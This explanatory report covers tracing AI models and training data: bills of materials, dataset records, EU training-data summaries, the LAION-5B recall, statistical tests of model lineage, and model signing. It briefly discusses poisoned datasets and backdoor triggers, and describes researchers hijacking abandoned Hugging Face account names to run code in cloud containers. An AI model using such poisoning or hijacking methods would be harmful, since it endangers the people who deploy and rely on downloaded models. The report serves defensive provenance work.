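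The Act sets separate duties for high-risk AI systems, which include many medical products. According to *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the documentation these systems will need overlaps with the G7 list, and an AIBOM could supply part of it. Some of the information must also go to deployers such as hospitals. These duties are not yet in force.

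The United States has no comparable general rule, but it does require SBOMs for some medical devices. Since March 2023, anyone seeking approval for a "cyber device" has had to give the Food and Drug Administration an SBOM, and the agency can refuse to accept an application with an inadequate one. The requirement covers software components but doesn't explicitly cover datasets or the earlier models from which a model was derived.

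### Secrecy and cost

Friedman and Leiserson note that many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data and models' lineage as trade secrets. The missing fields will therefore often concern "precisely the suppliers whose models are most widely used". Article 53 doesn't solve this problem, because it still protects trade secrets.

Companies have already won a similar argument over SBOMs in cars. The US Commerce Department proposed that car makers and importers file an SBOM or a hardware equivalent every year to show that they weren't using prohibited Chinese or Russian technology, but companies objected that the information was sensitive. Morgan Lewis reports that the final rule, which took effect in March 2025, lets companies keep the records and produce them on request. This lets a regulator investigate a suspected problem, but customers can't search the records when an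 advisory comes out.

Some reasons for secrecy are legitimate. A hospital group that fine-tunes a model on patient records cannot publish them, and a company that spent millions on a dataset doesn't want to show competitors how to reproduce it. But a developer may also want to leave the lineage field blank to hide that it distilled a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms.

An AIBOM can identify a dataset without including it. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends recording references to datasets, descriptions of how developers processed them, and cryptographic links such as hashes. If a developer publishes only the hash of a private dataset it bought, and someone later finds poisoned documents in that dataset and publishes the same hash, anyone can see that the developer's model is affected. This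 works only for identical files. Two companies that filtered the same web crawl differently would have different hashes, even if the same 250 poisoned documents remained in both versions.

When a developer withholds information, marking the field as incomplete is better than leaving it blank. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the fields for training data and lineage in every record and have suppliers mark missing information as a "known unknown". CISA's distinction between unknown and withheld information in ordinary SBOMs is more useful here, because an investigator can press a developer to disclose a dataset name it withheld, but not one it never knew.

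Openness also has an economic benefit, because when customers can't see where a model came from, a developer who uses carefully sourced data has trouble charging more than one who doesn't. But every extra field takes time to fill in, and Friedman and Leiserson warn that vague requirements could push companies to collect data that does little to reduce risk. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can easily afford to keep a record, and the main obstacle is its desire for secrecy. Volunteers have little to hide, but they don't have time for the paperwork.

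Automation could quickly solve the volunteers' record-keeping problem because three repackaging groups account for over a fifth of recent Hugging Face downloads. These groups already have the parent model and the finished file, so a small change to their upload scripts could add the parent's exact revision and the new file's hash to every record.

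## Recording where training data came from

If an AIBOM lists a dataset called `dosing-notes-v3`, an investigator knows what to look for but not how anyone made it. A provenance record fills that gap by stating where a dataset came from, who made it and what they did to it. Suppose the research group behind the hospital's chatbot put the dataset together itself. Its record might contain these entries:

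| Field | Example entry | Why an investigator would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Notes from two hospitals; drug leaflets from a web crawl in March 2026 | The dangerous dose may already be in a leaflet |
| Collection method | Export from patient records; a crawler that skipped PDF files | Tables of children's doses may be missing |
| Filtering | Removed duplicates and notes under 20 words | Short notes may have contained corrections |
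| Labelling | Two pharmacists marked each dose safe or unsafe | One of them may have made a systematic mistake |
| Licence | Research use only | It limits who could lawfully have reused the data |
| Synthetic data | 10,000 answers written by a named model, with its version and system prompt | The fault may come from that model |

### Datasheets, Croissant and the OASIS draft

In 2021, Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like the ones manufacturers supply with electronic components. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a datasheet covers why the makers created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, processed and labelled it, what it is and isn't suitable for, and who maintains it. Datasheets are written in prose, so they can explain the reasons for a decision, but software can't reliably search them. They also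 suit a single dataset better than a training mixture of several hundred datasets.

Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets from MLCommons, a consortium that develops standards for machine learning. According to *Croissant Baker* (2026), a Croissant record has four parts: a general description with the licence and creators, a list of files, the structure of the data inside them, and details that matter for training, such as which examples are for testing. Version 1.1, which MLCommons (2026) released in February, can also link a dataset, a file or a single example to its source data, the processing steps and the people or software responsible. An investigator could use those links to trace a bad example back to its source.

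MLCommons counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata, but few probably contain such links. Hosting sites generate most of this metadata from the data files, which show a dataset's structure but not its origin. *CroissantMiner* (2026) notes that information on provenance, collection methods and known biases exists only in the papers that introduced the datasets. It also cites a 2024 study which found that uploaders had completed the responsible-AI sections of Hugging Face's dataset pages less than 2% of the time. Uploaders have no new incentive to provide this information under Croissant 1.1, although it gives them a better place to record it.

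The Data & Trust Alliance, a business group, designed its standards for companies deciding whether they can rely on a dataset. The standards cover eight areas of metadata. Bobbit, in *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, says they are meant to show who is responsible for data, what has happened to it and how people are using it. The standards body OASIS has since taken over the work. It published a draft on 7 May 2026 and asked for comments by 12 June (*Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01*, 2026).

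### Why a dataset is harder to identify than a software package

Anyone who downloads version 2.14.1 of Log4j gets the same files, but this is often not true of datasets, some of which contain only links to the data. LAION-5B, which developers have used to train image generators, is a list of more than 5.85 billion web links with captions. Two developers who download the images a year apart will get different collections, because some pages will have disappeared and others will have changed. An attacker can also take over an address on the list and put a different image there. LAION, the German non-profit that made the dataset, computed hashes of the original images in early 2023 so that users could reject replacements, but the hashes can't recover images that have disappeared.

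A single hash of a whole dataset can't show that two slightly different versions are related. Hashing each item separately works better, because the items that survive filtering still match. But resizing an image or adding a space to a document changes that item's hash. Perceptual hashes, which stay similar when images look similar, tolerate small edits but produce some false matches.

Version numbers help if maintainers update them whenever the data changes. Croissant uses the three-part version numbers common in software and has guidance on datasets that grow continuously, including how to manage the hashes of files that keep changing.

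Developers also rarely train on each dataset exactly once. They might filter a web crawl, use a tenth of what remains and repeat an encyclopedia three times. Two models with identical lists of datasets can therefore have been trained on different documents. To determine whether a model was trained on a particular poisoned page, its developer would need to keep the sampling settings and filtering code, or a list of every document used. A list of 10 billion documents, stored as 32-byte hashes, would take up 320 gigabytes, which a company that can train on that much text could easily store.

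Synthetic data, which an AI model generates, makes the lineage longer. It can carry that model's influence, so an investigator may also have to examine the model's training data.

### Missing and wrong licences

In the best-known audit of dataset records, *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined 1,858 text datasets from 44 collections that developers used for fine-tuning. They searched papers, code repositories and dataset pages for the licence each dataset's creators had chosen, then compared it with the licence listed on three popular sites. GitHub listed no licence for 72% of the datasets, Papers with Code for 70% and Hugging Face for 69%.

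Of the 1,289 datasets with no licence listed on Hugging Face, the audit found a licence elsewhere for 894. Dataset creators were therefore mostly not to blame for the missing information.

Licences on the three sites were more permissive than the authors intended for 16% to 29% of the datasets. Those figures include restricted datasets whose licence a site left blank. Outright mislabelling was rarer but still common on Hugging Face, where 122 of the 432 datasets restricted to non-commercial or academic use had a label that allowed commercial use. Mahari and colleagues think contributors often mistook a project's code licence for its data licence.

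A licence should be one of the easier fields to get right, because it is a single line and has legal consequences. Tracing the original sources took far more work, and volunteers had to look through about 500 papers. People had repackaged many datasets several times, each time citing only the previous package. The audit's remedy was to generate a "Data Provenance Card" for each dataset, which developers can join when they combine datasets.

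Record-keeping was already improving at the time. Only 12% of the audited datasets released in 2023 had no licence, compared with roughly 50% to 80% in the years before 2022. The hubs may also have improved since, but disclosure still appears poor. In 2026, only 39.35% of popular models on Hugging Face had any dataset declared in machine-readable form.

### The EU's public summary

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, in addition to providing documentation to companies that build on the models. The summary requirement also applies to free and open-source models. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

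The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the compulsory form. It covers every stage of training and has sections on public datasets, private datasets, web crawling, user data, synthetic data and other sources. A provider that modified another general-purpose model must name the original, and a provider that used another company's general-purpose model to generate training data must name that model too. Both entries should link to the named model's summary where one exists, so a reader could trace a model's ancestry from summary to summary, including through distillation.

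The fields on datasets are less useful. A provider must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type used for training. If a provider trained on 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) of public text, a dataset of 290 billion tokens could go unnamed, and a few hundred poisoned documents would fit into a far smaller one. For data licensed from rightsholders, the provider only has to state that it has such licences and whether they cover text, images or something else. It must name other private datasets only if their use is already publicly known. If two companies bought the same faulty collection of dosing advice, readers might not be able to tell from their summaries that both had used it.

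| Scheme | Form | What it describes | Main obstacle to tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Prose | One dataset | Software can't reliably search it |
| Croissant 1.1 | Machine-readable file | One dataset | Provenance fields are optional |
| OASIS draft | Machine-readable file | One dataset | Unfinished when OASIS published it in May 2026 |
| EU summary | Public form | All of a model's training data | Small and private datasets can go unnamed |

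Early compliance was poor. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four summaries, none of them from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. It also assessed a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, though Microsoft may not have meant it as a summary. Where the form asks whether the developer used public data, that document stated that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

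Most large developers published summaries once fines became possible on 2 August 2026. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, lists 80 summaries in its latest count, and 46 models that appear to need one but don't have it. Those 46 include OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is likely a parent of many other models because its weights are open.

The new summaries are vague. In August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that most providers named Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without stating which of its dated versions they had used. Without the version, no one can check whether a given page was in the training data, and providers could fix this by adding a single line. The form also requires a list of the domains that supplied the most crawled content, normally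 the top 10%, but no provider had named the websites it crawled.

The Lab has graded 64 summaries so far. Every one from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a D+ for usefulness, while those for the Swiss AI Initiative's open Apertus models received an A+. The grades measure how well a summary serves people such as copyright holders, which isn't quite the same as helping someone trace a fault. Bria AI also earned an A+ for an image model trained only on licensed data. The form requires very little information about such data.

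In their first disclosures under a California law, OpenAI and Anthropic similarly gave only general descriptions of their training data, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

### Recalling LAION-5B

On 19 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse. Developers had used the dataset to train popular image generators, including Stable Diffusion. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* reports more than 3,000 suspected images. Thiel confirmed that 1,008 links still worked and led to actual or likely abuse images.

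LAION withdrew the dataset the same day and urged everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it. LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist only a day before they became public. Coordinated disclosure would have given it time to take down the dataset before the findings came out, but would have made less difference to the copies already on other people's computers, which LAION could not reach.

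LAION then had to find the links without opening them, since looking at the images could be illegal. The Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and a Canadian child-protection organisation supplied 16.2 million hashes of known abuse images and their addresses, and Thiel supplied more. LAION compared them with the hashes it had computed in early 2023 as a defence against poisoning. It found and removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 from Stanford, and thinks most of the others were already dead.

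This figure can't refute claims that the dataset contained many thousands of such links, although LAION argues that it does. Hash matching finds only images that the child-protection organisations already know about, and the exact hashes LAION used would miss a known image that someone had resized.

LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, in two versions on 30 August 2024. LAION had scored every image for how likely it was to be unsafe, and nearly all the matches scored very high. One version therefore leaves out a further 65 million (approximately) high-scoring images with suspicious text. The other leaves out about 176 million, including most pornography.

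An ordinary software recall notice lists the faulty items, but a list of the illegal links in LAION-5B would have been a directory of child abuse images. Re-LAION-5B leaves out tens of millions of harmless entries along with the illegal ones, so anyone with an old copy can delete every entry missing from the new version without learning which links were illegal. Owners of datasets made from LAION-5B can do the same if they know where their data came from.

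### What happened to the models

Cleaning the dataset did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. Thiel praised LAION's work but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

An old version of Stable Diffusion stayed on Hugging Face for eight months after the Stanford report called it the most popular model for generating explicit images. The company Runway removed it the day before LAION released the cleaned dataset and a few days after a researcher asked why it was still available. Runway described this as the planned retirement of a model it no longer maintained. Nobody had recalled the model the way LAION recalled its data, and people who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

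The surest way to remove the influence of bad data from a model is to retrain it without that data. A developer that saved a checkpoint before training on the data can start from there. If the data was spread throughout pre-training, the developer has to start again from random weights, which is extremely expensive for a large model. Some developers of smaller models prepare for this by training separate parts on separate portions of the data, so that they need to retrain only one part. In every case, the developer needs to know exactly which examples to leave out and where all copies of them are.

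Even retraining might not have fixed the fault in this case, because an image generator that has learned what children look like and what pornography looks like may be able to combine the two without having seen an abuse image. If so, training on the version of Re-LAION-5B with most pornography removed would do more to prevent the behaviour than removing 2,236 links.

Machine unlearning is the cheaper alternative. The developer trains the existing model a little further to stop it producing the unwanted material, while trying to preserve everything else. As of 2026, this can make a behaviour much rarer, but developers have no reliable way to confirm that the underlying knowledge is gone. A differently worded prompt or more fine-tuning may bring it back, and Casper and colleagues regard removing knowledge from open-weight models as an unsolved problem. Unlearning is a more reasonable stopgap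 when the developer hosts the model, because the developer can also filter outputs and control who fine-tunes it.

A backdoor with a known trigger is easier to remove than a broad ability, because the developer can train the model on examples that contain the trigger and then test whether the trigger still works. The difficulty is finding the trigger.

Retraining or unlearning does not repair the models that other people have already made from the faulty one. Each developer who fine-tuned the faulty model would have to repeat that work on the repaired version, and any synthetic data generated with the old model would remain in other developers' datasets.

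### Privacy, copyright and secrecy

Thiel could examine LAION-5B because anyone could download it. An outsider can't run the same search on a private dataset, so a developer that keeps its data secret could have the same illegal images and avoid the scandal. This gives developers an incentive to keep their data secret, which is the strongest argument for requiring disclosure from all of them.

Mahari and colleagues list copyright and the effort involved as reasons developers don't acknowledge their data sources. A list of crawled websites would help an investigator find poisoned pages, but it would also help publishers decide whom to sue. The AI Accountability Lab found that no training data summary it examined mentioned any of the sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training. The Commission tried to limit the conflict by requiring developers to list only the largest domains they crawled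 and letting them keep their exact data mixture secret.

It also recommends that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they trained on content from a particular domain. A safety researcher who found poisoned pages could similarly ask each developer whether it had trained on content from the domains hosting them, and developers wouldn't have to publish a full list. But the recommendation is voluntary, and the researcher would have to trust the answers.

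Publishing hashes instead of the data itself can still reveal private information. If a record is short and predictable, such as a patient's name and diagnosis, an outsider can guess it, hash the guess and see whether the result matches a published hash. Developers can prevent this by mixing a secret key into every hash, but then only someone with the key can check for a match.

A regulator could hold that key. Developers would give the regulator keyed hashes of every document they trained on, and it could check a list of poisoned documents against all the hashes and privately warn the affected developers. The EU's AI Office already has some of the necessary powers and sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But the Commission's form doesn't require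 hashes, and a regulator can only request records that developers have kept.

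## Recording and testing which model came from which

When a dataset or base model turns out to be faulty, someone has to find all the models made from it. The easiest evidence to collect is what uploaders declare, but Hugging Face's `base_model` field is optional and nobody verifies the entries.

### What uploaders declare

Laufer and colleagues joined the declared links into family trees. In one example, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, and only two of its 18 direct children had children of their own. Some other families ran to nearly 40 generations. Longpre and colleagues found that models two or more derivations deep accounted for 7% of downloads, so most people use models much closer to the root.

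Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found that fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face named a parent model. Some of the rest are small models trained from scratch, which have no parent to name, so derivative models name their parents more often than that figure suggests.

Uploaders may also name an earlier ancestor instead of the model's direct parent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) examined about 800,000 models and found that some 60% lacked documentation or said nothing useful about their origins. From a sample of 500 model cards, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the remaining models named their actual parent. Many named only the root of the family. In the hospital example, the volunteer who compressed ward-chat-8b might declare only base-8b. The hospital would then receive warnings about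 the base model but not about the research group's fine-tune.

Some missing parents are easy to recover from a model's other files. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) searched the prose of model cards for the names of other models, in 2,055 cases where the parent was known. The search found the right parent 54.3% of the time, and that parent was almost always the first model mentioned. The people who uploaded these models were probably more careful than average, since their models' parents were on record.

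Uploaders also often don't label how they made a model from its parent. This matters for warnings because a quantised copy keeps nearly all of its parent's behaviour, while a fine-tune may not. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* predicted the missing labels from configuration files and tags. This raised the number of traceable chains from 31,795 to 131,788, though some of the predicted labels will be wrong.

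### Models with several parents

Because merged models have several parents, researchers draw lineage as a directed acyclic graph instead of a tree. Arrows run from parents to children, and no path leads back to its starting point. Horwitz and colleagues mapped about 63,000 models this way. Merging was about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models, and almost a third of the mapped models belonged to one connected group of language models.

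Distillation adds another kind of parent model. If a developer fine-tunes a Llama model on answers written by a Qwen model, the new model gets its starting weights from Llama and may pick up behaviour from Qwen. The graph should mark the two links differently, since investigators need different tests to confirm them.

### Matching answers

If a model's parent is undeclared or disputed, investigators can test for one. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a method that requires only sending prompts and reading answers. It works because fine-tuning usually changes a model only modestly, so parent and child often choose the same next token.

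The investigator starts with T short random prompts that are hard to continue predictably. "To be or not to" would be useless, since most models would answer "be". Both the suspected child g and the possible parent f receive every prompt, and the investigator compares the first token of each answer. The match rate is

μ = (1/T) Σⱼ 1[f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ)]

where xⱼ is the j-th prompt, and the bracket counts as 1 if the tokens match and 0 if they don't.

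Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the investigator needs a baseline. This comes from m control models, which have similar abilities to f but are not ancestors of g. Each has its own match rate with g, μᵢ. A z-test then checks whether μ is higher than μᵢ by more than chance would explain:

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2μ̄(1 − μ̄)/T)

Here μ̄ is the average of the two rates. A larger z gives a smaller p-value, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the true rates were equal.

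Running many tests makes a false positive more likely, so Nikolić and colleagues use the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With m tests, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/m, the next at most 0.05/(m − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. They count the result as evidence of descent only if every p-value meets its threshold.

Suppose g matches f on 420 of 1,000 prompts, and there are three controls:

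| Control | Matches with g | z | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 5.6 | 0.00000001 | 0.017 |
| B | 330 | 4.2 | 0.00002 | 0.025 |
| C | 350 | 3.2 | 0.0006 | 0.05 |

All three pass, so the investigator concludes that g probably descends from f. If control C had matched 400 times, its p-value would have been 0.18 and the test would have been negative. But with 10,000 prompts and the same match rates, the p-value would fall to 0.002 and the test would be positive again.

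Using more prompts doesn't always improve the test, because it can make a small difference statistically significant even when the difference comes from similar training data rather than descent. Nikolić and colleagues found that with more prompts, recall (the share of real descendants found) rose but precision (the share of positive results that were right) fell.

The evaluation covered more than 600 models from Hugging Face, in one collection of models with 1 to 4 billion weights and another of smaller ones. When the task was to pick a model's parent from a list, 3,000 prompts gave precision of 90–95% and recall of 80–90%. Choosing the prompts more cleverly gave similar results with only 500. Precision was close to 100% on the easier task, where the investigator named one suspected parent in advance.

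Precision depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four random controls, it dropped to 55% in the first collection and below 10% in the second, which included many specialised models. An investigator testing a medical chatbot should include other medical models as controls, because otherwise shared medical vocabulary could look like shared ancestry.

### Comparing weights

Investigators who have both models' files can get much stronger evidence. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) relies on the order of units in a network's layers being arbitrary. Two models trained from different random weights may develop similar units, but not in the same positions, whereas fine-tuning leaves the units where they were.

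The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other. If the models are related, unit 1 tends to pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on, whereas the pairing looks random if they are unrelated. A rank correlation measures how well the order is preserved and gives a p-value for each layer. The test then combines these p-values.

Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for a computer's usual number format. One of the models, Llemma, descends from Llama 2 through fine-tuning on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2-70B.

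A positive result shows that two models are related but not which came first. Two fine-tunes of the same base model also count as related, so investigators need other evidence, such as release dates, to tell a parent from a sibling.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a weight-comparison tool that is practical for routine use. It samples 100–300 megabytes of a 7-billion-weight model instead of downloading all 15 gigabytes, and takes about two minutes. In the main test, it identified the right parent for all 13 models and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. With only 107 pairs tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

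The tool also matches compressed copies to their originals, which a hash can't do. A 4-bit copy of a Mistral model had a similarity score of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model. The tool could therefore probably match the volunteer's file to the research group's fine-tune, if that fine-tune were in its database. But rounding to 4 bits changes the weights about as much as light fine-tuning does, so the tool can't always distinguish a compressed copy from a lightly fine-tuned one.

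Researchers can measure these error rates only if they already know which model came from which, and they mostly learn this from documentation. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) compared how models' output probabilities changed when prompts were altered, and found the correct parent in all 22 of its cases. Structured records identified 15 of those parents, official written statements identified six, and weaker evidence identified the last. Such benchmarks leave out poorly documented models, which are the ones investigators most need to test.

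### Reconstructing a whole family tree

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, tried to recover entire trees, including the direction of each link, without access to any weights. Their method needs the probability that each model assigns to text the investigator supplies. Fine-tuning a model on a task raises the probability it assigns to that task's examples, and models later derived from it inherit some of the increase.

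For each task, the method takes the average log-probability that a model assigns to the correct answers and subtracts the same average for a possible parent. Suppose someone fine-tunes a base model on maths and then fine-tunes the result on translation. The final model will have improved on the maths model only at translation, but on the base model at both tasks. The true parent should therefore be the candidate over which the child shows a single improvement.

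The score for each possible parent is

s = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δₘᵢₙ|)

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the largest and second-largest changes and δₘᵢₙ is the lowest. If the final model's changes relative to the maths model are 0.5 for translation and 0 for maths, the maths model scores 0.5. If its changes relative to the base model are 0.5 and 0.4, the base model scores only 0.1. An algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score.

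The researchers built 25 trees from three base models and seven tasks. The table shows how often each method chose the right parent. The "task lists" variant works out which tasks each model has learned and looks for a parent that has learned exactly one fewer.

| Method | Using the fine-tuning examples | Using new examples of the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring tree | 0.740 | 0.558 |
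| Task lists | 0.837 | 0.500 |
| Matching answers | 0.620 | 0.507 |
| Always naming the base model | 0.317 | 0.317 |

Without the fine-tuning examples, the method was barely better than matching answers. In trees based on Llama-3.1-8B, it was right only 23% of the time, worse than always naming the base model. Comparing weights recovered every link in every tree, but not the direction of the links.

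In the main experiments, the investigator also knew the base model and the possible tasks, and had access to every model in the tree. These conditions rarely hold on a public hub. The method better suits a company that pays a contractor to fine-tune a model, supplies the training examples and wants to check the model it gets back.

### Heavy retraining, merging and disguise

| Test | Access needed | After heavy retraining | After merging | Against deliberate disguise |
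|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching answers | Prompts and answers | May miss the parent | Can name only one parent | Untested; altered answers could hide the link |
| Comparing weights | Both models' weights | Worked after 750 billion more tokens | Shows kinship, but not the recipe | Simple version fails if someone reorders the units |
| Comparing likelihoods | Probabilities for chosen texts, and examples of each task | Untested | Assumes a single parent | Untested |

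Matching answers can fail to identify the parents of a merged model. When the investigator starts from a list of possible parents, the test identifies a parent only if one model matches clearly better than every other model on the list. If a merged model agrees equally often with both its parents, the test finds no parent.

Weight samples can sometimes reveal how a merge was made. Most merging methods roughly average the parents' weights, so Bin Adil and Aamir look for the proportions that best reproduce the merged model. For Monarch-7B, whose maker had published a recipe of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, they recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But the investigator has to supply the right candidates. When Bin Adil and Aamir tested a descendant of Monarch-7B against a list that included the descendant's grandparents but not its true parent, the method assigned a proportion of 0.44 to a grandparent.

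Anyone can reorder the units in a layer without changing a model's behaviour, which defeats the simple weight test. Zhu and colleagues built a second version that compares two parts of each layer that must be reordered together. It still detected the relationship after they retrained individual layers from scratch, but unlike the first version, it doesn't give an exact p-value. Changing the number of layers can also hide a model's parent. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers, so a model with no match isn't necessarily original.

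Tests that compare model weights can't detect distillation. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) instead compares the student with an earlier model from the same family and measures which teacher's answers the student has become more likely to give. The method identified the right teacher with near-perfect accuracy in experiments, but it requires a suitable earlier model and a list of possible teachers. If the real teacher isn't on the list, the method should reject every candidate. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) points out that one earlier method has no built-in way to do this.

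### How much error is acceptable

The tolerable error rate for a lineage test depends on how the result is used. For vulnerability warnings, missing a descendant is usually worse than warning someone unnecessarily. But unrelated models vastly outnumber descendants, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many useless warnings.

Suppose 1,000 of a million models descend from a base model with a backdoor. A test with 85% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would find 850 of them and also flag 9,990 unrelated models. More than nine in ten warnings would be wrong, and people would soon ignore them. A reasonable target is to find 95% of descendants while letting up to half the warnings be wrong, provided each warning explains how to check for the backdoor. In this example, that requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, and a test on 107 unrelated pairs is far too small to establish it. Whoever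 sends the warnings should start with declared descendants, then test only undeclared models with a compatible architecture, and publish a general notice for everyone the search missed.

Licence enforcement needs fewer false alarms, because each one wrongly accuses somebody of breaking an agreement. Many links may need checking, since Laufer and colleagues found that the licence changed in 15% of 320,065 parent-to-child links, typically from a restrictive licence to a more permissive one, and sometimes against the parent's terms. At 90–95% precision, 5–10% of accusations would be wrong. A sensible limit for sending letters would be less than 1%, and the sender should ask for training records before making any threats. Testing one named suspect or comparing weights may be accurate enough, but investigators should also publish their comparisons with unrelated models.

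In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied copying. The correlation has to be judged against the range for unrelated models, which was roughly 0.3 to 0.7. No neutral party was able to repeat the analysis.

A developer that kept a record of its training can produce stronger evidence, even if the suspect model's weights are secret. Models tend to memorize examples better when those examples appear late in training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether a suspect model's memorization follows the order of the developer's training examples. If the developer shuffled the examples randomly, an unrelated model should match that order only by chance. In all but six of more than 40 fine-tunes tested, the probability of such a strong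 match occurring by chance was about one in 100 million or less.

Assigning blame for a fault requires the most certainty. A method that picks the right parent 74% of the time would point to the wrong developer in about a quarter of cases. Even a perfect ancestry test wouldn't show who caused the fault, because the fine-tuner may have introduced it. Before blaming the parent's developer, investigators should reproduce the fault in the exact version of the parent that the fine-tuner used. A signed training record could identify that version.

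## Signatures and attestations that make a record trustworthy

An AI bill of materials is an ordinary text file that anyone who handles it can edit. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* warns that attackers could fake an unsigned one or insert malicious components unnoticed. Cryptography can prevent this, but people often expect a signature to prove more than it does.

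Suppose the hospital wants to check ward-chat-8b, the research group's fine-tune. It might ask three questions, each of which needs different evidence: whether the file has changed since release, whether the group published it, and whether the group made it from base-8b and the dosing notes.

The hospital can use a hash to check whether a file has changed, but only if it has a reliable copy of the original hash. An attacker who can replace the file on a web page can usually replace the hash posted beside it.

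A digital signature shows who published the file. The publisher computes it from the file's hash with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The hospital still has to know that the public key belongs to the research group.

An attestation is a signed statement that someone carried out a particular step on specific inputs and produced a specific output. For a model built from base-8b and a set of dosing notes, it would list the hashes of base-8b, the notes and the finished model. The signature proves who made the statement, but the statement's reliability depends on how the signer knows what happened.

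### Abandoned account names

Many programs check none of this and download a model by name. Hugging Face names have two parts, the account and the model, as in `example-med/ward-chat-8b`. When an organisation deletes its account, the account name becomes available again. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, showed how an attacker could use this.

Researchers looked through the Hugging Face models offered by Google's Vertex AI cloud service and found some whose owners had deleted their accounts. They registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded their own model under the old model's name, with code that connected back to their servers. When they deployed the model through Vertex AI, they gained control of the container running it. The same attack worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They also found thousands of public code repositories that referred to models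 whose names could be reused in this way.

Moving a model to a new account can make the attack harder to notice. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. If the owner then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and those programs download the attacker's model.

Google has scanned for abandoned models every day since Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, and it blocks their deployment. That protects Vertex AI's customers but not people who download directly from Hugging Face. They can protect themselves by requesting an exact revision of the model by its hash or by keeping their own copy. An AIBOM should also include the revision, because a name alone could later point to a different model.

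### How model signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a free tool for signing models in April 2025. Until then, model hubs gave no indication that an uploaded model matched the one its developer had trained, according to Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. A standard format followed in June, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. Signing and checking a model takes four steps:

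1. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer (which splits text into word fragments), and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The publisher signs the manifest. One signature covers the whole folder, so an attacker can't swap the tokenizer and leave the rest. The signature is a separate file, and the model itself doesn't change.
3. The signing service adds the signature to a public log.
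4. The downloader's tool hashes the files again, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature and the signer's identity.

The log is optional, since publishers can also sign with keys they manage themselves, but people manage keys badly. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Abu Ishgair and colleagues, 2024) found that about a quarter of the 2023 signatures on Maven Central, the main site for Java packages, were invalid. Nearly all the failures involved keys, most often ones that had expired or that nobody could find.

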